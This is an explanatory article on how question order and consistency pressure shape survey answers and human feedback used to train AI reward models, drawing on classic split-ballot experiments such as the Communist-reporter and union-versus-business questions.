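# Question order effects and consistency pressure in human feedback data

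## What are order effects, and how is human feedback collected?

An order effect is a change in people's answers caused by what they saw or answered earlier. Survey researchers have studied these effects since the 1940s, because the questions in a questionnaire have to come in some order and each one can affect the answers to those after it. AI developers now collect human judgements in a similar way. They ask people, called raters, to judge an AI system's writing one item after another, and they use the judgements to train the system. This method is usually called reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. If a rater's tenth judgement depends partly on the first nine, the system learns from that dependence too.

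### One rater's session

Suppose a rater starts a batch of tasks by labelling a chatbot's reply to a question about sleeping pills as harmful or not harmful. The rater then judges whether the same reply does what the user asked, and then scores its overall quality from 1 to 7. Next, the rater makes three preference comparisons, judging each time which of two responses to a prompt is better. Finally, the rater has a conversation with a system that offers two replies to each message. The rater picks one, and the conversation continues from that reply for several turns.

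The session is invented, but it combines real practices. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how OpenAI built InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT. Contractors ranked responses, and for evaluation they also rated each output from 1 to 7 and answered eleven yes/no questions about it, including whether it gave harmful advice. *Preference Data*, Lambert's chapter in a textbook on RLHF, explains that when raters state a preference at every turn of a conversation, the conversation traditionally continues with the answer they chose.

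The order of questions about a single item is one of several things that could sway this rater's answers. After calling the reply harmful, the rater may give it a lower overall mark than someone who gave the overall mark first.

The order of items can also matter. A mildly careless reply may look worse at the start of a session than after a dangerous one. Raters also change during a session, even when no particular item sways them. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues, 2023) lists growing familiarity with the task, preferences that shift during questioning, and varying effort as reasons why the sequence of queries affects responses.

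A rater's own earlier answers can also affect later ones. Someone who has twice preferred the shorter response may pick the shorter one a third time because switching would look arbitrary. This is consistency pressure, the pull to make a later answer fit one already given. It is easy to confuse with the effect of having seen the earlier items. A second rater who read the same two pairs without choosing would have the same exposure but no earlier choices to be consistent with. Swapping the order of two questions changes both the exposure and the earlier choices, so a swap alone cannot separate their effects. In the conversation, the effects are even harder to separate because each choice also determines what text the rater sees next.

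Position bias, the tendency of some people to favour whichever response appears first or on the left, is a separate problem from question order effects. Surveys show a similar bias. *When Online Survey Respondents Only Select Some That Apply* (Lau and Kennedy, 2019) reports that when a list of personal traits was shown in varying order, 57% of respondents endorsed whichever trait came first and 42% whichever came last. This bias does not depend on earlier answers, and the usual remedies work within a single comparison. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019) randomised the order of the samples that human raters saw in final evaluations, and *Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training* (2026) had AI judges evaluate each pair of responses in both orders. Neither precaution stops one comparison from influencing the next.

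### From judgements to a reward model

Feedback comes in several forms. In what Kaufmann and colleagues call critique, a person judges one piece of behaviour on its own, often with a yes or no. Examples include harmfulness labels and the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons under a chatbot's replies. In a rating, a person gives a single response a number. In a comparison, a person picks the better of two responses or ranks a larger set. People can also correct what a system did or explain in words what was wrong with it.

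Developers mostly train on comparisons and rankings, and tend to keep ratings as supplementary information. According to Kaufmann and colleagues, comparisons are appealing because people find them easier than absolute ratings, and because the other response provides a visible baseline, whereas a rating depends on the standard the rater has in mind. However, each comparison carries little information. Comparisons protect against the order effect of a rater growing stricter over the afternoon, since the stricter standard applies to both responses, but they don't protect against a rater who settles on a criterion early, such as brevity, and keeps applying it.

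Many interfaces record how strong a preference is. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), participants rated two side-by-side responses on a five-point scale from "A much better" through "about the same" to "B much better". Anthropic's early work used an eight-point scale, which rules out ties. Lambert notes that developers still reduced these graded answers to a binary signal, chosen or rejected, before training the reward model.

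Such answers are not very steady. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, ten participants judged the same pairs again after three days, with their earlier choices hidden, and preferred the same response in 68% of 75 comparisons. The researchers found the "slightly better" judgements so unstable that they tested their models only on the "much better" ones. This instability need not be an order effect, because people waver between two similar responses for many reasons, but it adds a good deal of noise that makes order effects harder to detect.

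A reward model turns the judgements into scores. It is a model, usually a neural network, that takes in a prompt and a response and puts out a single number. To fit the numbers to raters' choices, developers need a rule that links scores to choices, and the standard one is the Bradley–Terry model of 1952:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(a − b)))

Here a and b are the scores of responses A and B. If a is 2 and b is 1, the gap is 1, exp(−1) is about 0.37, and the probability that a rater prefers A is 1/1.37, or 73%. Equal scores give 50%, and a gap of 3 gives 95%. Only the gap matters, so scores of 12 and 11 also give 73%. *Models for Paired Comparison Data* (Cattelan, 2012) points out that comparisons alone therefore cannot show whether a person likes both options or dislikes both.

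Training fits the scores to the raters' choices. For each comparison, the developers' program uses the current scores to compute the probability of the rater's actual choice, and takes the negative logarithm of that probability as a penalty. In the example, the penalty is 0.31 if the rater chose A and 1.31 if the rater chose B. The program then adjusts the network to lower the average penalty over the whole dataset. Ouyang and colleagues had raters rank between four and nine responses to each prompt, which yields between 6 and 36 pairs per ranking. They then trained the language model further, using the reward model's scores as the reward.

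### The assumption of independence

Combining the penalties in this way treats each judgement as independent of the ones before it, given the scores. The formula contains only a and b, with no term for what the rater has just read or chosen. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) lists independence across pairs ("no annotator effects") among the assumptions of the Bradley–Terry model, and adds that these assumptions often fail in practice. *How Humans Help LLMs* (2025) describes an idealised assumption behind much reward modelling, that each label is a random draw from the preferences of the whole population, as though a new person made every comparison. It says developers have adopted this assumption widely and "(unconsciously)".

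Suppose each of the rater's three comparisons pairs a short response with a long one, and the short one scores higher by 1. If the judgements are independent, the rater picks the short response all three times with probability 0.73 × 0.73 × 0.73, or 39%. If the rater instead decides the first comparison on its merits and then repeats that choice to be consistent, the probability rises to 73%. The second and third picks then add no information about the responses, yet they count as much as the first in training. Real raters are unlikely to be this rigid, so the example shows only the direction of the error, which is to treat repeated evidence as new.

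Statisticians have long known that comparisons made by the same person tend to be correlated. Cattelan treats outcomes as independent when a different person makes each comparison, but calls dependence the more realistic assumption when one person makes many. The review's running example is a study of 303 students in Vienna who compared six universities in fifteen pairs. Students with good French were more inclined to choose Paris, and that inclination would apply to every pair that included Paris. Statisticians can account for this by adding a person-specific term to each option's score. However, that term represents a stable preference, which is the same whatever order the pairs come in, so the model would need something else to capture dependence on the order.

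Ouyang and colleagues ran into a related problem when training reward models. The comparisons from one ranking task were "very correlated", and when they shuffled all the pairs into one dataset, the reward model overfitted after a single pass, fitting its training examples too closely to do well on new ones. They solved this by processing all the pairs from a prompt together. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), the textbook that contains Lambert's chapter, attributes the correlation to the shared prompt. Processing the pairs together therefore deals with correlation within one ranking, but doesn't show whether that ranking influenced the rater's next one.

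*Preference-Based Dynamic Ranking Structure Recognition* (2025) defends the assumption as a standard simplification that holds approximately when comparisons come from different people or different times, and cites good reported results from RLHF algorithms that rely on it. Those results suggest that the assumption is tolerable on average, but they don't show whether raters who work through long runs of similar items meet that condition, and a long run by one person fits it poorly.

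### The split-ballot experiment

Survey researchers test for order effects with a split-ballot experiment. *An Alternative Approach to Testing Survey Questions* (2024), from NORC, a research organisation at the University of Chicago, describes the standard design. Researchers divide the sample at random into two halves, give each half a different version of the questionnaire, and compare the answers. The versions may differ in wording or answer options, but in a test of question order they contain the same questions in a different sequence.

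Pew Research Center's *Writing Survey Questions* describes a December 2008 poll that used this design. Interviewers asked people whether they were satisfied with the way things were going in the United States and whether they approved of how George W. Bush was handling his job as president. Among those asked about Bush immediately beforehand, 88% said they were dissatisfied with the state of the country, compared with 78% of those who were not asked about Bush first. The order of the questions hardly affected approval of Bush.

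Random assignment lets researchers attribute a difference in answers to question order. The version a person receives does not depend on their earlier answers or personal characteristics. Pew Research Center explains that researchers can therefore generally be confident that differences between the groups do not come from who is in them. With a decent sample, a ten-point gap between the groups' answers is good evidence of an order effect.

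The gap between 88% and 78% doesn't show which figure is better. The Bush question may have reminded people of something they would have considered anyway, given more time, in which case 88% is closer to their settled view. It may instead have turned a question about the country into a second verdict on the president, in which case 78% is closer. The data fit both explanations. Averaging the two groups doesn't solve the problem, because the average still reflects both contexts. Pew Research Center, which randomises question order, says this spreads the bias across the questions but does not eliminate it.

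Researchers need evidence from outside the experiment to decide which of two versions of a question gets more accurate answers. In a comparison of question formats, Lau and Kennedy asked 4,581 American adults about unwelcome experiences, such as losing a home to foreclosure. They randomly assigned half to tick all that applied on a list and the other half to answer a separate yes/no question for each experience. The share reporting an experience was on average 8 percentage points higher with the yes/no questions. They judged the higher figures more accurate because earlier research had found that people are more likely to conceal an embarrassing event than to invent one. Some AI feedback allows a comparable check, because a developer can verify whether a response contains a factual error and so can tell which question order led raters to catch more errors. It is hard to see what the outside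 standard would be when raters are asked which of two acceptable replies is better.

The same experiment would work with raters. A developer could randomly assign half of them to judge harmfulness before overall quality and the other half to do the reverse, or give two groups the same items in different sequences. But the developer cannot assign how a rater answers the earlier question, and consistency pressure depends on that answer. The survey literature is also unlikely to supply a rule for predicting the outcome. Smith (1982), in *Conditional Order Effects*, wrote that after more than forty years of study, question order was probably "the least developed and most problematic aspect of survey research".

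### A call to use survey methods

Eckman, Plank and Kreuter (2024) make the fullest early argument for bringing this tradition into AI in their position paper, *Insights from Survey Methodology can Improve Training Data*. They observe that a labelling screen often looks just like a web survey, with a prompt and a set of possible answers, but few AI researchers have any training in collecting data from people. They acknowledge that a labelling job repeats nearly the same question, often until the rater chooses to stop, whereas a survey asks many different questions and then ends. Labelling questions are also mostly about an outside object rather than the respondent. Preference questions are closer to survey questions in this respect, since "which response is most helpful?" asks for an opinion. Opinions are more vulnerable than other answers because people often form them only when asked.

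Eckman and colleagues' best example of a survey finding that carries over to labeling is about format. In a 2023 experiment by Kern and colleagues, raters looked for hate speech and offensive language in tweets. Some raters judged both on one screen, and others judged each on a separate screen. Separate screens led to more labels of both kinds, much as separate yes/no questions do in surveys, and models trained on those labels performed better on several measures. Eckman and colleagues had less evidence about order. They predicted that a very hateful post would make later posts seem less hateful, cited preliminary evidence for this, and listed as open questions which tasks and raters order affects most. They recommended showing items in random order, testing instructions on a small group first, and publishing the details of how a dataset was made, because other researchers need those details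 to test hypotheses about task order.

Others have since taken up the argument. *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (2025) treats raters' judgements as survey measurements, which reflect the interface as well as the person. In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) ask whether raters have any preference about a response before they are asked for one, and propose checking whether answers stay the same when the presentation order changes. Their own experiments tested the effects of repetition and wording instead. They note that most widely used feedback datasets lack the repeated items and timing information that such checks require. Lambert adds that, as of 2026, no developer of an open model has released its full human preference data together with the methods used to collect it.

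## How does the wish to be even-handed change survey answers?

In 1948, interviewers asked about 1,200 Americans whether the United States should let in Communist reporters to send news back to their home countries. When this question came first, 37% said yes. When it followed a question about whether a Communist country like Russia should admit American reporters, 73% said yes. The survey researchers Herbert Hyman and Paul Sheatsley published the experiment in 1950, and its result is one of the best-known question order effects. *Generalization of Classic Question Order Effects Across Cultures* (Stark, Silber and colleagues, 2018) uses it to illustrate how much one question can change the answer to another.

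Howard Schuman and Stanley Presser repeated the experiment in a national survey in 1980. They asked whether the United States should let Communist reporters come and "send back to their papers the news as they see it" and, in nearly the same words, whether a Communist country like Russia should let American reporters in. According to Smith's counts for 344 respondents, 57.5% would admit Communist reporters when that question came first and 76.5% when it came second. Support for admitting American reporters fell from 82.9% when that question came first to 66.1% when it came second.

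### Why both answers move

Someone who hears the Communist question first can answer it by thinking only about Communists, and many Americans distrusted them enough to say no. The next question is whether Russia should admit American reporters. Most people would like to say yes, but some say no again because it looks unfair to claim for their own side what they have just denied the other. In the reverse order, people readily agree that Russia should admit American reporters, and then find it hard to refuse Communist reporters. The wish to be even-handed therefore lowers support for the favoured side, or raises support for the disliked side, depending on which comes second.

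Schuman and Jacob Ludwig set out this explanation in a 1983 paper on what they called the norm of even-handedness, the rule that two parties in similar positions deserve similar treatment. Their evidence included a 1947 poll in which Gallup asked about 2,600 Americans whether labour unions should be free to spend money to help elect or defeat political candidates, and whether businesses should. Support for unions was 23.2% when the union question came first and 16.3% when it came second. Support for businesses was 13.3% when the business question came first and 23.6% when it came second.

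People preferred unions to businesses by ten points, but a poll that used only one order would barely have shown it. Among those asked about unions first, 23.2% supported unions and 23.6% supported businesses. Among those asked about businesses first, 13.3% supported businesses and 16.3% supported unions. The preference is clear only in a comparison of the two groups' first answers, which were 23.2% for unions and 13.3% for businesses.

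When each was asked about second, businesses got more support than unions, the opposite of what people preferred. If hearing about the other party had merely reminded people to be fair, the two should have had about the same support. The 1980 reporter figures show the same reversal, with 76.5% for Communist reporters and 66.1% for American ones. This suggests that people matched their second answer to the position they had taken in the first, and did not simply work out what a fair rule would be. But other thoughts could also have carried over. Someone who has just been worrying about business money in politics may view union money less favorably.

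Smith thinks effects of this kind are probably the strongest that one question can have on another, and expects them to shift the answers to both questions usually, if not always. When the link between two questions is logical, as with public spending and taxes, a shift in the answers to only one of them is more likely.

Stark and colleagues propose three conditions for the effect. People must accept the norm. They must favour one party over the other, because otherwise they would answer the first question much the same way whichever party it concerned. And they must not already have compared the two parties while answering the first question. The second condition is the easiest to check, because it can be seen in the answers to the first question. When researchers repeated the union and business questions in other countries, the results largely supported this condition.

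The third condition suggests that educated people might show a smaller effect, if they are more likely to think of the other party without prompting. Schuman and Ludwig looked for a difference by education and found none. In 1996, Narayan and Krosnick analysed four such experiments together and found a larger effect among less educated people, but the more recent results of Stark and colleagues agree with Schuman and Ludwig's.

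Education has also been suggested as a reason the reporter effect shrank. In 1948, support for admitting Communist reporters was 36 points higher when the question came second, but in 1980 it was only 19 points higher. Nearly all of the change was among people who heard the question first, whose support rose from 37% to 57.5%, while support among those who heard it second stayed close to 75%. By 1980, more people may have thought of fairness without being prompted, and people may also have disliked Communist countries less. Smith's *American Attitudes Toward the Soviet Union and Communism* reports Gallup polls in which 88.5% of Americans rated Russia unfavourably in October 1953 and 73% did so in January 1980. Either change would reduce the effect, and the reporter figures cannot show how much each contributed.

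In 2014, Klein and colleagues published the results of repeating the reporter experiment in 36 samples, 25 of them American. They replaced the Communist countries with North Korea or another country that suited the place. The effect was statistically significant in only 36% of the samples, but highly significant when they combined the samples. Stark and colleagues attributed the failures largely to small sample sizes, because 28 of the samples had fewer than 150 people, or fewer than 75 for each question order. With groups that small, researchers would usually miss a shift of ten points. The combined result is therefore better evidence than the number of failures.

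### Even-handedness and returned favours

Survey researchers sometimes call this rule the norm of reciprocity, and Stark and colleagues use "reciprocal behavior" to mean following it. "Reciprocity" more often refers to a different rule, that someone who has received a favour should return it. The people in these surveys were deciding how to treat two parties, and had received no favours from the Communist reporters, unions or businesses they were asked about.

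The union and business questions are clearer evidence of even-handedness than the reporter questions. A respondent could see the reporter questions as a bargain in which the United States admits Russian reporters in exchange for access to Russia. Businesses give unions nothing in return for the freedom to spend money on campaigns, yet the same pattern appears. Marking up a chatbot's reply because the chatbot had been helpful a few minutes earlier would be closer to returning a favour, and these experiments give no reason to expect raters to do that.

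The survey studies give some reason to expect even-handedness among raters, although nobody in them judged an AI system's output. A rater who has just labelled a joke about one religion as acceptable may feel obliged to accept a similar joke about another religion, even if it would have seemed offensive on its own. Many items have no such counterpart. For example, a rater who goes from a cooking question to computer code has no second party to treat fairly.

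### When the earlier answer matters

Smith argued in 1982 that the effect of an earlier question often depends on how a person answered it, and called this a conditional order effect. Researchers had long assumed that simply being asked the question caused the effect, so that it influenced everyone in roughly the same way. The wish to be fair should produce a conditional effect, because someone who has just said that Communist reporters should be kept out has a reason to say the same about American reporters, while someone who would let Communist reporters in has no such reason.

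The 1980 reporter data seem to fit a wish to be even-handed. Among people who refused Communist reporters, 21.6% would admit American ones when the Communist question came first, compared with 40.0% when it came second. Among people who would admit Communist reporters, almost everyone would admit American ones in either order (99.0% and 96.2%). Smith found a similar dependence on the earlier answer in several other pairs of questions.

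The column headings in Smith's table assign these percentages to the opposite question orders, apparently by mistake. Smith writes in the same paper that asking about Russian reporters first reduces support for American ones, which fits the data only if 21.6% belongs to that order. The number of people in each cell also supports this reading. Under the printed headings, support for Communist reporters would have been lower after the American question than before it, the reverse of the 1948 result.

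According to a footnote in the paper, question order also changed the answers to the Communist question, and therefore who counts as having refused Communist reporters. When that question came first, 74 of 174 people refused, compared with only 40 of 170 when it came second. The people missing from the smaller group are probably those most moved by fairness, who had already said yes to American reporters and felt they had to say yes again. The two groups of refusers therefore contain different kinds of people, even though question order was assigned at random.

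Smith's percentages and counts together give the number of people behind each combination of answers:

| Answers | Communist question first (174 people) | American question first (170 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Admit both | 99 (57%) | 125 (74%) |
| Refuse both | 58 (33%) | 24 (14%) |
| Admit American reporters only | 16 (9%) | 16 (9%) |
| Admit Communist reporters only | 1 (1%) | 5 (3%) |

In each order, 16 people refused Communist reporters but would admit American ones. The percentages differ only because 74 people refused Communist reporters in one order and 40 did in the other. In both orders, around nine in ten people gave the same answer to both questions, and the order mainly affected whether that answer was yes or no. When the American question came first, admitting both was 17 points more common and refusing both was 19 points less common. Plausibly, about 18% of respondents would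 have admitted both in one order and refused both in the other. With so few people in each group, that estimate could easily be off by ten points.

Comparing only people who gave the same answer to the American question can be misleading. Among those who would admit American reporters, 89% would also admit Communist ones when the American question came first, and 86% when it came second. In this group, the order seems to make almost no difference, yet across all respondents, asking the American question first raised support for admitting Communist reporters by 19 points. A developer who sorted raters by an earlier label would face the same problem whenever the order of the tasks had affected that label.

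The problem is smaller in an experiment on national service from the 1982 US General Social Survey. Interviewers asked whether people would favour requiring all young men to give a year of service, either in the military or in civilian work such as in hospitals. They asked the same about all young women, and varied which question came first. According to Smith, 43.4% strongly favoured service for men when that question came first, and 33.1% when it followed the one about women.

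Smith, in *Thoughts on the Nature of Context Effects*, divides respondents by their answer about service for women and counts everyone who favoured service for men, strongly or not. Among people who opposed service for women, 39.0% favoured it for men when the question about men came first, and 28.4% when it came second. Among people who favoured service for women, the figures were 98.3% and 98.9%. Opponents of service for women made up 35% of respondents in one order and 39% in the other, so the groups being compared were much more alike than in the reporter experiment, and the drop among opponents is better evidence that the effect depends on the earlier answer.

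The lack of change among supporters is harder to interpret. People who favour service for women should, if they want to be fair, favour it for men as well, but nearly all of them already did, so there was little room for an increase. The same is true of people who would admit Communist reporters. To see whether a yes also encourages another yes, researchers have to ask about the more popular option first. Support for service for women was about four points higher when the question about men came first, but a difference that small could be due to chance. The rise in support for Communist reporters after the American question is much stronger evidence.

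None of these comparisons shows whether people have to state the earlier answer for it to affect the next one. Smith expected a stated position to have more influence than one that a question only brings to mind, but acknowledged that nobody had demonstrated this. If someone opposes service for women, thinking about that view may be enough to change their answer about men, even if they never state it.

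## When do earlier questions pull later answers closer, and when do they push them apart?

The questions about reporters made people's two answers more alike, but other pairs of questions push answers apart. Schuman and Presser sorted the known cases into types in their 1981 book on survey questions, and Smith reproduces their scheme. Some pairs consist of two specific questions, such as one about each of two politicians. Others combine a specific question with a general one, such as one about marriage and one about life as a whole. In both kinds of pair, the later answer may move towards the earlier one (a consistency effect) or away from it (a contrast effect).

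Schuman and Presser distinguished these effects from position effects, which do not depend on what the earlier questions were about. Respondents may become more open as an interview goes on, or they may tire and answer carelessly. When people rate a series of items on the same scale, an item tends to get either its highest or its lowest average rating when it comes first.

"Consistency" here describes how the answers moved, not why, so a consistency effect need not come from consistency pressure.

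### Answers that move closer

Wang and Busemeyer (2013), in *A Quantum Question Order Model Supported by Empirical Tests*, illustrate a mathematical model of order effects with a Gallup poll from 6 and 7 September 1997. Gallup asked 1,002 people whether they thought Bill Clinton and Al Gore were honest and trustworthy. Half were asked about Clinton first, and half about Gore first. For Clinton, 50% said yes when his question came first and 57% when it came second. For Gore, the figures were 68% and 60%. In a 2002 review of the poll, Moore called this a consistency effect because the gap between the two men shrank from 18 points when each was asked about first to 3 points when each was asked about second.

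The 3-point gap compares second answers, which came from different halves of the sample. Within each half, Gore stayed well ahead, by 60% to 50% among people asked about Clinton first and by 68% to 57% among those asked about Gore first. People moved their second answer only part of the way toward their first, whereas respondents in 1947 ended up treating unions and businesses almost alike. Fairness is a less likely explanation here because, although it may require equal rights for two parties, it doesn't require believing that two men are equally honest. It is more likely that people took their opinion of one man as evidence about the other because Clinton and Gore worked together.

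Questions about marriage and happiness are the standard example of consistency between specific and general answers. In the 1980 General Social Survey, 56.1% of people with very happy marriages said they were very happy in general when the marriage question came first, compared with 47.5% when it came second. Among people with less happy marriages, the figures were 11.5% and 8.8%. Smith reasons that most married people call their marriage very happy, so thinking about it improves their view of life, while the others have no such happiness to carry over. However, Smith notes that a similar experiment by Schuman and Presser had a conflicting result.

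The correlation between the two answers is a better measure, because it captures people who move down as well as those who move up. Schwarz and Bless (2007), in *Mental Construal Processes*, describe a 1991 survey in which the correlation between satisfaction with marriage and satisfaction with life was 0.32 when the life question came first and 0.67 when the marriage question did. The share of the variation in one answer that the other accounts for therefore rose from 10% to 45%. When respondents answered questions about their job, leisure time and marriage before the life question, the correlation was only 0.43.

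Smith describes two ways this could happen. A person may reason that marriage is the most important part of life, so a happy marriage must mean a happy life. Or memories of the marriage may be the first to come to mind. Only the first involves an effort to fit one answer to the other, but the recorded answers look the same in both cases.

### Answers that move apart

Kalton and Schuman (1982), in *The Effect of the Question on Survey Responses*, describe an experiment in which interviewers asked about the standard of driving in general and among younger drivers. When the general question came first, 34% said that standards were lower than they used to be, compared with 27% when it came second. The order did not affect answers about younger drivers. It changed answers to the general question only among respondents aged 45 or over, for whom the percentage saying that standards were lower was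 12 points smaller when that question came second.

One possible explanation is subtraction, in which people who have just given their opinion of younger drivers assume that the next question is about everyone else. Another is contrast, in which people still count younger drivers but find driving in general less bad by comparison. Smith suggested asking people afterwards which drivers they had been thinking of, because subtraction should make them mention younger drivers less often. The effect is not a general rule, since the researchers who ran the driving experiment got a contrary result in another experiment of the same kind.

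Schuman and Presser found a larger effect in 1979 with two questions about abortion. One asked whether a married woman who does not want any more children should be able to get a legal abortion. The other asked the same about a woman whose baby has a strong chance of a serious defect. Support for legal abortion for the married woman was 60.7% when that question came first and 48.1% when it came second. Support in the case of a birth defect was about the same in either order, at 84.0% and 83.0%.

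Schuman and Presser favoured subtraction as the explanation here too. Someone who hears only that a woman wants no more children may imagine reasons such as the risk of a birth defect. After a separate question about birth defects, the person sets that reason aside and has less cause to approve.

### Testing the subtraction explanation

If this is right, the order should matter only to people who accept a birth defect as a good reason for abortion, because the others have no favourable reason to set aside. Smith compared the two groups. Among people who accepted abortion for a birth defect, support for abortion for the woman who wants no more children fell 13.1 points, from 69.2% to 56.1%, when her question came second. But among people who rejected it, support fell almost as much, by 12.8 points, from 19.2% to 6.4%. This comparison is sounder than the one for the reporter questions, because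 the order did not change how many people accepted abortion for a birth defect.

The second group's percentages, though, come from only 10 of 52 people in one order and 3 of 47 in the other, so the true fall could be close to zero or as large as 25 points. The two falls are therefore nearly equal partly by luck. The result counts against subtraction but does not rule it out.

Smith offers several other explanations. Simple contrast could affect both groups, since even someone who opposes abortion for a birth defect may see it as a stronger reason than not wanting another child. The earlier question may also change how people interpret the later one. After a question about one special circumstance, they may assume the next is about a woman with no special circumstances, which would lower support in both groups. Third, it is unusual to approve of abortion when a woman wants no more children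 but not when there is a birth defect, and some people who gave those answers may have been unsure or inattentive. Answering the easier question about birth defects first may have given them time to sort out their views.

Asking people to explain their answers has not settled whether subtraction or a change of meaning causes the order effect. Stark and colleagues cite a 1985 study in which Bishop and colleagues asked people why they favoured or opposed abortion for a woman who wants no more children. Nobody mentioned birth defects, which counts against subtraction, because people can hardly set aside a reason they never considered. Kalton and Schuman reported that people's explanations in response to similar follow-up questions did not differ between the two orders. This counts against a change of meaning as well, although people may not be able to report everything that influenced them.

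### A model that predicts the direction

Schwarz and Bless proposed their inclusion/exclusion model in 1992 to explain when an earlier question pulls a later answer closer and when it pushes it away. They argue that people judge something by comparing a mental picture of it with a standard, and that people form both on the spot from whatever comes to mind most easily. The judgement moves towards information from an earlier question if that information becomes part of the picture, and away from it if it becomes part of the standard.

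In *Scandals and the Public's Trust in Politicians*, Schwarz and Bless asked some participants to recall German politicians who had been involved in a scandal, then asked all participants how much they trusted politicians in general and three particular politicians. Recalling the scandal lowered trust in politicians in general but raised trust in the three individuals. Disgraced politicians belong to the general group, so recalling them makes the group look worse. When people judge a different individual, the disgraced politicians can only serve as a standard, and that individual looks honest by comparison.

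The model also predicts a larger effect when an item comes to mind alone than when it comes to mind with several others. This fits the finding that the correlation was lower when people had answered questions about work and leisure as well as marriage. Schwarz and Bless also cite a 1993 study in which earlier questions affected political judgements less as an election approached, presumably because more information about the candidates came to voters' minds by then.

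The model also allows for subtraction, but Schwarz and Bless expect it to be rare. An earlier question must remind people of something they would have considered anyway and make them leave it out, without making it a standard of comparison. They produced subtraction in a 1998 experiment by reminding participants that a respected politician held an office that kept him out of party politics. Participants then rated his party lower but did not change their ratings of other parties. A new standard would have changed those ratings too, so researchers can use them to tell contrast from subtraction.

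The result of the Clinton–Gore poll is hard to predict from the model. Neither man is part of the other, so the model would seem to predict contrast, but their ratings moved closer. Perhaps people thought of both as members of one administration, and the model allows people to judge someone by the group they belong to. But to predict this, a researcher would have had to know beforehand how respondents would group the two men. The marriage and abortion questions raise a similar difficulty. People seem to have counted their marriage as part of their life even though they had just answered a question about it. If they set birth defects aside because they assumed that nobody asks the same thing twice, it is unclear why they did not set their marriage aside too.

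A rater who labels a reply as harmful and then gives it an overall score faces a similar pair of questions. The rater may count the harm again and lower the score, or may assume the harm is already recorded and score only the rest. The survey experiments do not show which is more likely, but telling raters whether to include harm in the overall score would probably help.

### The same questions in twelve countries

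Between 2013 and 2015, Stark and colleagues ran the union and business experiment and the abortion experiment in surveys of 25,640 people in 12 countries. On the union and business questions, respondents clearly preferred one side in seven of the 11 samples. The shift expected from even-handedness appeared in six of those seven and in none of the other four. In the United States, support for letting businesses spend money on campaigns was 5.1 points higher when that question came second, while support for letting unions do so was 5.6 points lower when the union question came second.

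Denmark is an especially good test because people there preferred businesses to unions, by 46.1% to 33.0%. As predicted, the American pattern reversed, and support for unions rose by 5.2 points when the question about businesses came first. Icelanders also preferred businesses, but the order did not change their support for unions, and their support for businesses rose instead. In the other countries, support rose for the side people liked less, but support for the side they preferred fell only in the United States and Canada.

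The abortion results are harder to explain. Stark and colleagues reasoned that both contrast and subtraction require people to find a birth defect a much more compelling reason for abortion than not wanting more children. They checked this by comparing support in the two cases when each question came first. People found a birth defect more compelling in 11 of the 14 samples. The order effect appeared in ten of those, though it was only marginally significant in one of the two American samples. But the effect also appeared in Denmark, Norway and Sweden, where people supported abortion about equally in both cases. The table gives results from eight of the samples.

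| Sample | Birth defect, question first | No more children, question first | No more children, question second | Change (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States (Gallup) | 72.9% | 65.0% | 54.8% | −10.2 |
| Canada | 88.0% | 80.1% | 72.1% | −8.0 |
| Germany (German Internet Panel) | 91.5% | 80.2% | 59.6% | −20.6 |
| Portugal | 88.4% | 66.4% | 52.0% | −14.4 |
| Japan | 67.0% | 41.2% | 42.9% | +1.7 |
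| Denmark | 91.4% | 91.5% | 81.6% | −9.9 |
| Norway | 85.9% | 85.9% | 75.2% | −10.7 |
| Sweden | 95.3% | 93.4% | 90.0% | −3.4 |

In the three Scandinavian countries, people may have approved of abortion in both cases but found one reason much stronger, a difference that a yes/no question would hide. Stark and colleagues compare this to calling two stones heavy although one weighs much more. A rating scale would show whether there was such a difference. But this does not explain why, across the samples, the size of the order effect was almost unrelated to the difference in support between the two cases. Japan had the largest difference, nearly 26 points, and no order effect. Two unusual features of the Japanese survey could each matter: it was the only one conducted entirely face to face, and it asked whether an abortion would be "OK", not whether it should be legal.

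Education did not explain who was affected by question order. In the abortion experiment, only three of 56 tests for a difference by education were statistically significant, about as many as chance would produce. When the researchers combined all the samples, the effect was slightly weaker among more educated people. They take this as evidence against subtraction, which they think requires mental effort and should therefore be more common among educated people. That assumption may be wrong, since people routinely work out what a question leaves out in ordinary conversation.

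Survey researchers often hope that question order will shift everyone's answers by a similar amount, so that comparisons between groups still hold. This was mostly true in Stark and colleagues' data, where countries with high support in one order also had high support in the other, with correlations between 0.91 and 0.99. But individual comparisons can still go wrong. Canada and the German Internet Panel had nearly the same support for the woman who wants no more children when the question about her came first, but differed by 12.5 points when it came second. Comparisons between age groups in the driving experiment have the same problem, because the order affected older people and not younger ones.

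### How long effects last

Separating two related questions with unrelated ones may not prevent an order effect. According to Smith, studies by Schuman, Kalton and Ludwig (1983) and Bishop (1987) found effects that weakened little or not at all, even across a long run of other questions. In 1982, Kalton and Schuman had reported that the abortion effect seemed to disappear when unrelated questions separated the two items, though they wanted to see the result repeated.

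Tourangeau and colleagues later analysed the available experiments together and concluded that intervening questions do weaken order effects. Smith agrees, and suspects that the earlier studies had tested unusually strong order effects. In Smith's research, questions about feeling powerless or ignored lowered people's confidence in the first institution on a list of 13 but had no significant effect on the other 12, so a single answer may sometimes be enough to end an order effect.

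But some effects seem to persist even when other questions come in between. Smith (1988), in *Context Effects in the General Social Survey*, found that about 37% of people said they belonged to a church-affiliated organisation after earlier questions about pornography, compared with about 31% after questions about smoking, drinking and education. In both versions, questions about 14 other kinds of organisation separated these earlier questions from the one about church-affiliated organisations. Smith speculated that people may have wanted to appear more religious after questions about pornography, or may have interpreted "church-affiliated" more broadly.

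These studies measured the gap between two questions by the number of other questions in between, not in minutes, so they are a poor guide to how long an effect would last over a rater's working day. The questions in between were also mostly unrelated to the ones being tested, while consecutive items in a rater's work are usually similar.

### How common order effects are

Many experiments have found no order effect, even between questions on closely related subjects. Schuman and Presser looked for unplanned effects in a 1971 Detroit survey, where other experiments had incidentally changed what came before 113 attitude questions. Answers differed significantly on eight of these questions, compared with about six expected by chance, and Schuman and Presser judged three of the eight differences to be real effects.

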